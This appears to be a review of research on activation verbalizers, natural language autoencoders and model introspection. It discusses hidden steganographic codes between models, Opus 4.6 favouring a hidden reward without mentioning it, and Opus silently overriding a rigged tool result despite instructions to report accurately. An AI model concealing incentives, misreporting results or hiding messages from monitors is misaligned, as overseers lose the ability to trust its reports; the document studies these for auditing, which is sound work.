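Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code hidden in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. The verbalizer might use a semicolon in its description whenever the original text is in French. A reader would see nothing unusual, but the reconstructor could learn to infer French from the semicolon.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by rewriting the descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing should disrupt a code based on particular words, and shuffling the points should disrupt one based on their order. Translating the descriptions into French changes nearly every word while keeping the meaning. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code based on wording or order therefore can't account for much of the reconstruction.

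Removing contradictions to make the description coherent did lower the FVE substantially, as did shortening it to two or three sentences. Both changes also remove information, so the drop in FVE doesn't indicate that the descriptions contain a code. But it does suggest that the reconstructor uses some of the contradictory claims.

These tests would miss a code based on meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote about cats when the activation represented dogs, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap, a paraphrase or a French translation would still be about cats. The FVE would not change, and every reader would be misled. Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from a description.

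Denamganaï therefore tested the released NLAs by giving a verbalizer's descriptions to a reconstructor from another NLA. The reconstructor receives a description and several short accounts of a conversation, only one of which is true. It converts each text into a vector and picks the account whose vector is at the smallest angle to the description's. If a verbalizer and its own reconstructor share a private code, that reconstructor should pick the true account more often than one from another NLA.

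For Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstructor from the Gemma-3-12B NLA did no worse than Qwen's own. For Gemma, its own reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording. Denamganaï interprets this as a private convention, but Gemma's reconstructor comes from a larger model and may simply be better at reconstructing from either NLA's text.

An NLA could also succeed without a code by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they limited descriptions to under 500 tokens and used activations from longer passages, so a description couldn't copy a whole passage. But copying the end of a passage may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads activations from twelve neighbouring tokens, and its longest quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A reconstructor trained on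 only the last twelve tokens of the text, without any description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8. In other evaluations, Bazzani and Mossing found little sign that the copying made the NLA's descriptions less useful.

### Editing the description of a rhyme

If a description captures something the target model uses, then changing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this reasoning in the experiment with the couplet about a carrot, where they changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

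In the verbalizer's text for the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The direction for steering was

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

where AR stands for the reconstructor. Taking the difference cancels errors that the reconstructor makes equally in both versions. They then changed the activation h at the line break to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

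With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At this strength and above, Opus 4.6 no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house, so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

A more demanding version of the experiment failed on Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, instead of adding Δ to it, and the model didn't change its rhyme. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used a layer that earlier research had linked to planning. They may have been reading Opus at a layer where the plan was visible but had less influence on the output.

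The success with Opus may also have a less interesting explanation. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so Δ may make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it has a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty, and used the resulting vector to steer the model at one token of the system prompt. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the vector worked better than a random one.

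Since the edit didn't insert any particular number, the vector must have affected something that comes before the choice of a number. This is better evidence than the rhyme, but small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

### The replies in Russian

An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and seemed to show the model persistently treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The word did not appear to have triggered the switch, since the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

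They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't mentioning languages at random.

This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. The model would have learned from such examples to look for signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

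The search is a strong check because its result didn't depend on the NLA, and the data could easily have contained no such examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the examples as the cause of the behaviour. That is very likely, but retraining the model without them would test this more directly.

A fixed question would probably have missed this explanation. Someone who sees an unexpected reply in Russian might ask an activation oracle what language the reply will be in, or whether the model is confused. A correct answer to either question would leave out the model's belief about the user. Training a probe would have required labelled examples of that belief, which nobody would collect before suspecting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that could have led them to the same observation.

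A broad enough question might still have worked. Huang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their decoder on questions about what a model assumes about its user. But if the researchers had asked an oracle directly whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle could have guessed "yes" from the question. The NLA received the same general prompt for every activation, so its repeated mentions of Russian are better evidence than a "yes" would have been.

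### The ignored tool result

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to find the answer by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

This could be deliberate deception, or the model could have paid little attention to the tool. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that answer. They mentioned deception and an incorrect report only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

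They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before the tool returned anything. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active when it read the tool's result. Both affected the final answer, but the 91 feature, which came from the model's own calculation, had more influence.

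The graph supports the claim that Opus calculated the answer in advance and relied on it. It provides much less evidence about deception. The descriptions before the answer don't mention a plan to deceive, but a verbalizer can leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that there was no plan.

Anthropic has also used NLAs in this exploratory way to look for a hidden objective and for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. In all three cases, most of the evidence for the conclusion came from the experiment or search that followed the description.

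### Describing the difference between two models

An auditor often wants to know what fine-tuning has changed in a model. Both versions represent the prompt in much the same way, so most of what a verbalizer could describe is irrelevant to this. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore subtract one model's activation from the other's at the same token, as Karvonen and colleagues had done for their oracles:

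Δ = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

If the activations are (3, 2) and (3, 1), their difference Δ is (0, 1). Subtracting removes everything the models have in common. The verbalizer then describes Δ as if it were an ordinary activation.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since the verbalizer has only learned to describe whole activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first used analogies to test whether adding and subtracting activations changes the descriptions accordingly. For "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", for example, they added the activations for "Greece" and "Baghdad" and subtracted the one for "Athens", which should lead the verbalizer to mention Iraq.

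They tried 30,176 combinations on each of the NLAs for four open models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the missing word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The verbalizer might have produced "Iraq" from "Baghdad" alone, so they also checked only the cases where the third word by itself never led to the answer. The rate was still 77% to 82%. This is strong evidence that the verbalizer responds to the combined vector, at least for simple relationships between single words.

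The researchers also tested whether an NLA still works on a fine-tuned version of its target model. For Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, light fine-tuning to keep a secret word had little effect on the FVE or increased it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. The NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code. An NLA may therefore need retraining after a major update, and the researchers suggest measuring how far the activations have moved before relying on an old one.

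Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the method to 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, each with its own secret word. The prompts were ordinary requests unrelated to the secret words, such as one for a joke about a barista. For most of the versions, the descriptions of the differences still included the secret word.

The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and in the markers that divide up the conversation. Within the user's message, the success rate for most versions was below 30%. A language model's activations at each token don't depend on later tokens, so the activations before the user's message are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor can therefore look for the secret without thinking of a suitable prompt or letting the model produce any text.

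Subtraction may not be necessary for this task. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies unchanged verbalizers directly to the activations of twelve models with secret words, and finds the secret word in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. The two studies used different prompts and ways of counting, so their figures don't show which approach is better.

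A few of the apparent successes were accidental. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often the descriptions for one version contained the secret word of another. This was rare for most words, but the Qwen verbalizer wrote "book" in 40% of the descriptions for versions that had a different secret, so its correct answer for the "book" version proves little. Since the method rescales every difference to a standard length, the verbalizer may well produce a confident description even when the difference is tiny or mostly noise. Comparing several fine-tuned models, as they did, is a sensible way to detect this.

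Secret words are easy to score because each is a single word. A harder test, similar to the earlier one for activation oracles, used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An auditing agent again tried to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning and received a grade from 1 to 5.

| Method | Risky finance | Bad medicine | Extreme sports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
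| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Questions to both models, no activations | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering, and needs no training. The NLA did better than the agent that could only question the models, but worse on average than the other two methods.

Part of the reason may be the style it learned in the warm start. Its descriptions usually begin with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mention finance only in passing. The agent repeatedly saw the same remarks about format and took them to be the main finding. So the guesses Claude wrote to start training still affected what an auditor noticed, even though later training rewarded only reconstruction.

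Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued the reinforcement learning on a mix of analogies and differences between models. They added a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever the description contained the secret word or the answer to the analogy. They trained on six secret words and tested on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Wrong secret words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, so the verbalizer hadn't just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share that named the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

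The bonus relies on known answers, which NLAs were meant to do without, and the result depended heavily on the size of the bonus. With a bonus half as large, results on secret words showed little lasting improvement, and nearly every description came to mention hints and secrets, regardless of the activation. The verbalizer had learned what kind of model the activations were likely to come from, and it included that in its descriptions.

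## Can a model describe its own internals better than another model can?

The verbalizers in activation oracles and NLAs start as copies of the target model, which makes sense if a model can describe its own activations better than another model can. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model can report on its internals when simply asked, that it can learn to do so with training, and that it can do so more accurately than another model of equal ability.

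Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without having to observe their own behaviour. A model can report correctly on itself without such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which a model wrote a sentence and then estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. If the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

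### Injected concepts

In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out this kind of inference by changing a model's activations directly and checking whether the model noticed. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words:

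v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

Lindsey then told the model in a prompt that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its activations on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied v by a chosen strength and added the result to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

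Steering a model towards a concept makes it talk about that concept, so it wouldn't be surprising for the model to write "bread". It is harder to explain why the model would notice an injected thought, since nothing about bread makes "yes" a better answer than "no". A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

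Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Success peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. When Lindsey injected the concept at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injected thought. The replies became incoherent at much higher strengths.

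The injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The content of the injected vectors also mattered. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then detected only 9 of 100. The prompt also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

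Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations when not told to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the corresponding concept into the activations before that reply, the model more often answered that the word was intentional and gave a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect, so the answer depended on an earlier internal state, even though the stated reason was false.

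Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

### What does the model notice?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

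When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, whereas partial access to the injected content should have produced guesses related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept mainly because steering eventually pushes them to talk about it. Writing the concept word into the model's earlier reply improved naming more than detection, which supports this conclusion.

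Some of the detections probably came from a bias towards saying "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, an injection at one strength led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, Qwen detected real injections at a higher rate than either of these, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

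Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, provide better evidence against the idea that injection simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected readily and injected the difference between the two vectors, in one direction and then in the opposite one. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model should detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both in 23.3% of the pairs.

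Macar and colleagues also found that detection works through features in the layers soon after the injection, which suppress later features that promote the default answer, "No". Naming the injected concept relies on largely different parts of the network. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In tests of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, at each stage of its training, the ability to detect injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

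Assistant training also seems to suppress some of the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Models learn to deny having thoughts, which may well keep them from reporting concepts they can detect. Even so, the altered model both detected and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

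*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether these models detect interventions on their activations. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone changed its activations, so the design can't show which of the two the model detects. The paper therefore adds a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, without any intervention on its activations. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, it failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. With one wording of the question, it called real injections "injections" 40% of the time and "manipulated prompts" 38% of the time.

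The obsessive prompt isn't an entirely fair comparison, because some versions instruct the model to mention the concept in every reply, and a model could obey by claiming an injected thought about it. The researchers also had no access to Claude's activations. But their results fit well with those of Lederman and Mahowald, and Lindsey had also suggested that the models might be detecting anomalies. A model that detects anomalies in general would really be sensitive to its internal states, but a researcher could learn very little from its reports about what an activation represents.

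Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem with a test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which uses no injections. The test sorts short descriptions of actions into two groups according to a model's activations, shows the model labelled examples, and has it sort new descriptions. The model did well, but a simple classifier did at least as well using only the vectors for the input words, before the network had processed them. The model's success therefore does not by itself show that it knows its activations. When the groups came from a direction fitted to random labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

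### Can training improve self-reports?

Training can make self-reports much better. Macar and colleagues trained a constant vector and added it to Gemma's activations. This raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training data. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 55 points, and false alarms did not increase.

A model's self-reports can also become more accurate without any training on self-reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine to choose for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, so the model could not guess them from common sense. The model saw only examples of choices. In a separate conversation, the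 researchers asked it how much weight each attribute had.

After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to choose according to the intended weights well before it could accurately report the weights it was using.

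Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the model for a sign that its reports depend on the same information as its choices. They trained small additions to the early and late versions of the model, each for one new character, and estimated how much every part of an addition contributed to the choices and to the reports. For the 32 models with accurate reports, the contributions to choices and to reports had an average cosine similarity of 0.34, and both relied most on layer 38. For the 32 with inaccurate reports, the similarity was 0.08, and the choices relied most on layer 49. Perhaps the model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough for later layers to use. All the accurate models were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so the test may partly detect how long the model was trained.

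These models report lasting preferences, which they could have stored as facts about a character. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question about internal features and what causes an output. They obtained the correct answers from existing interpretability methods.

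The explainer learned to describe what SAE features of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, respond to. It received each feature's direction in place of a word's vector, and the training answer was Neuronpedia's label for that feature.

The explainer had to predict how replacing some of the target model's activations would affect its answer. The target read a text such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became.

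**Which part of the input matters.** The target answered a multiple-choice question containing a hint such as "Hint: B", then answered it again with the hint removed. The explainer had to predict the second answer. The researchers used 12,642 training questions for each target.

Without training, the models were very bad at the last two tasks. Qwen3-8B gave a fully correct account of 5.0% of the changes to its activations and 8.9% of the removed hints. After training, these figures were 64.0% and 83.4%. Untrained Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about two thirds of the test questions. This agrees with earlier findings that models rarely report using a hint.

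### Does the target beat other explainers?

Li and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean that a model trained to explain itself does better than other models trained to explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for information that nobody could reliably recover by studying behaviour alone. In Li and colleagues' feature experiments, the other model also receives the internal vector, so better explanations from the model being explained don't show that the information was unavailable to others.

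Several explainers received the same training on the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how well their descriptions of new SAE features agreed with existing labels. It also gives simulation scores for whole activations and for differences between two activations. These scores are based on the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
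|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

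The target clearly beat Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and very similar training, did as well as the target on all three measures. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on explaining its features, while Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5. A closely related model can therefore explain a target as well as the target can, or better.

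The labels used as correct answers were also imperfect. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score and attributed only about 28 to errors by the explainer and about 44 to poor labels. For example, one feature was labeled on Neuronpedia as responding to technical terms about computation, but the explainer correctly wrote that it responds to phrases of comparison or contrast.

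For the other two tasks, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B explain themselves and each other. The table shows how often the prediction was exactly right.

| Target and task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, changed activation | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama, changed activation | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama, removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

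This comparison is more convincing because its result doesn't come from one model simply being the better explainer. But little of the advantage seems to come from reading activations. When Li and colleagues left out the inserted activation, Qwen still correctly predicted 59.9% of the changes to itself, more than Llama did with the activation. In the hint task, the explainer never receives an activation.

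The explainer might be predicting the answer by working out what it would answer itself. If Qwen would choose C without the hint, a copy of Qwen has a good chance of predicting C just by answering the question. Singh and colleagues note that this could also explain why Binder and colleagues found that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Song and colleagues found that models are generally better at predicting similar models, but have no further advantage when predicting themselves.

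In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model on a fixed set of explanations, and its behaviour changed during training. The model's explanations then described its new behaviour better than the training explanations did, though it had not been trained on the change. This result may be harder to explain by similarity to a fixed target. It rules out mere imitation of the training answers, but the model could still have worked out its own likely behaviour by ordinary inference.

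### A shared format

The main objection to reading these results as introspection is that a model's own activations are already in a format it can process. Singh and colleagues argue that the self-explanation advantage follows from the architecture. Suppose one model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), while another does the reverse. When reading the first model's activations, the second could know just as much about animals and still call every dog a cat until it learned to swap the coordinates. The first model would label them correctly, but we wouldn't call that introspection.

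Li and colleagues' evidence fits this account well. They measured how similarly the target's SAE features respond in each explainer's activations. The similarity was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 89% for the instruction-tuned model and about 0% for Qwen, and explainers with more similar activations generally wrote better descriptions. Before teaching Llama-3.1-70B to write descriptions, they trained a linear map to translate the target's activations into the larger model's own. This closed about 80% of its gap to the target on SAE features, more than half on whole activations and about 40% on differences. The map is probably imperfect, so the remaining gap could also be due to format.

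The results for whole activations support the same conclusion. The training data for the explainers contained only SAE features. After this training, Qwen scored 21.1 on whole activations, less than half the score of an untrained Llama. It had apparently learned a mapping that worked for the features it was trained on but not for other vectors.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter for each target model to convert its activations into vectors that a single shared explainer can read. The system remained competitive with strong self-explanation methods on classification, fact retrieval and summarising, even when the models came from different families. The adapter supplied most of the information from the activation, while tuning the explainer mainly improved how it carried out the task. If better adapters closed the gap with self-explanation entirely, there would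 be no need to assume any special self-knowledge. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret, because an imperfect adapter could also explain it.

A cleaner experiment would keep the format the same and vary what the models have learned. Researchers could fine-tune two versions of one model lightly, giving each different random preferences like those of the fictional characters, and check that their activations remain closely aligned. They would then train both versions to explain activations, using examples unrelated to the preferences, and have each explain its own activations and the other's. If the advantage comes only from format, each version should do equally well on both, but a version with special access to its own states should do better on its own. The researchers would also need to ask the same questions without supplying an activation, since a version could answer from the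 preferences it had learned.

The tie between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B is the closest existing result. It favours the format explanation, but not decisively, because the two models probably share most of the features in the test. Even a clear self-advantage in the new experiment wouldn't show what kind of process produced it. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could be very accurate by following a simple rule, outputting "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long, without representing the activation as one of its own states.

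Any experiment with a verbalizer is also limited in what it can show about introspection. After the target finishes its run, a separately trained copy reads a saved vector from that run as part of a new prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The copy isn't observing its own processing as it happens, which Lindsey's models would have to do to notice an injection.

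Whatever its cause, the advantage is useful to researchers who want accurate descriptions. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, the target reached 71% of its final score for agreement with existing labels, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own, lower final score. Labelled features take money and computing time to produce, so starting from a model that already shares the target's format saves a lot of both.

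The best starting point may be a different version of the model under investigation. The instruction-tuned Gemma described its base model better than the base model described itself, probably because it was better at following the task. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something it learned in recent training may also do better with a copy from before that training, because of the blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found. The activations must not have changed too much for the earlier copy to interpret.

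## Does a description report what the activation holds, or what the describer guesses?

A copy of the target model reads the target's activations well, but it also shares most of the target's knowledge. When the copy describes an activation correctly, the information may have come from the activation or from the copy's own knowledge, and the description looks the same either way.

The verbalizer's paragraph about the father on warfarin shows four places a correct-sounding claim can come from. The drug names are in the user's message, so the verbalizer could have recovered them by text inversion, which only returns what a researcher can already read. The risk of internal bleeding may come from the verbalizer's own medical knowledge. The prediction about the coming reply may come from its training, because a verbalizer trained on descriptions full of predictions will write one about almost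 any activation. Or the target model may have connected the two drugs with the danger. The auditor learns something about the target's processing only in this last case.

### Scoring well without the activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether published tests of verbalizers require privileged information, meaning information about the target that can't be obtained from its input and output alone. The tests come from the work on Patchscopes and LatentQA. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

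| Model used as target and verbalizer | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These scores are averages over six kinds of fact. Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt at each question for every layer at which the researchers inserted the activation, and a single correct attempt was enough. The LatentQA decoder beat the text-only model on some kinds of fact. With Llama, for example, it named an athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the text-only model.

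Despite the near-tie, the decoder must have used the activations, because it never saw the text and had no other way to learn which country the question was about. But once it had the country, it could supply the currency from its own knowledge, so the test can't show whether the target model had retrieved "dollar".

Millicent Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion alone could produce such scores. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama that received no activations. With activations from every token, Llama's answers averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA decoder's. With only one activation, the reconstructions were much worse, but the answers still matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks.

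### When the two models know different things

A better test needs facts that only one of the two models was trained on. Millicent Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target model on these facts. In one version, the facts fit the names, so a person with a Portuguese-sounding name probably comes from a Portuguese-speaking country. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up the answers as well as the people.

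The LatentQA decoder, which had not learned any of these facts, averaged 0.33 when they fit the names, 0.04 when they were shuffled, and zero in the made-up world. The drop from shuffling was largest for countries, from 0.72 to 0.03. When the decoder read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it had evidently recovered the name and guessed from that. Patchscopes still scored about 0.25 on shuffled sports and board games, but it had many attempts and few popular answers to guess from.

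They also taught the verbalizer the facts about the made-up world. The table shows average accuracy according to which model had learned the facts.

| Who has learned the facts | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizers scored slightly higher when the target had no knowledge of the facts than when both models had it. If they were reading the target's knowledge, they should have scored zero in the first case.

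Several things make the other rows harder to interpret. When only the target had learned the facts, the answers were invented words the verbalizer had never seen, which may be hard to produce even from a clear signal. The other two rows come from an easier version with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing accounts for part of those scores. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, which suggests that the facts may not have been easy to read from those activations. The models were also small, and the methods were early.

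Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles more broadly, and these sometimes named secret words that were not in the text. So verbalizers can obtain privileged information, but a benchmark score doesn't show that they did unless the researchers controlled for what the verbalizer could answer without the activation.

A verbalizer unrelated to the target model would share less of its knowledge, but it may also read the target's activations poorly. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored at most 0.20 on any of the six kinds of fact, probably because the two models' activations differ in format. They suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

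### How often NLA descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims by comparing descriptions with the texts that produced the activations. They ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim, judge whether the text supported it, and classify how specific it was. For a passage on Korean history, a thematic claim might be that it is about records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim might name a historical figure, and the most specific claims cite details such as a quotation. The text supported about 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

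Most of the false claims were related to the text. One description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. The passage was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle.

Many of the false quotations probably come from a habit learned in the warm start. There, the researchers told Claude that it could include examples from the text, and Claude could copy them from the passage. The verbalizer learned to write quotations too, but it has only a vector to work from, so when it can't recover the wording, it makes it up. One description of the couplet about the carrot quoted "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which did not appear in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so this later training seems neither to cause most of the errors nor to remove them.

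Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions. They found errors in the answers harder to recognise than those in ordinary NLA descriptions, because the question gives the verbalizer something to build a story around. One verbalizer, given an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, explained the reply with an invented story about memorable brand names.

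Repetition helps somewhat to identify true claims. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. True claims recurred more often than false ones. However, the ten descriptions are not independent evidence. The same verbalizer produces all of them from similar activations, so it can also repeat a mistake.

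Even a far more accurate verbalizer would seldom write a description without any errors. Suppose a description makes 20 claims, each of which is true with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are true is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

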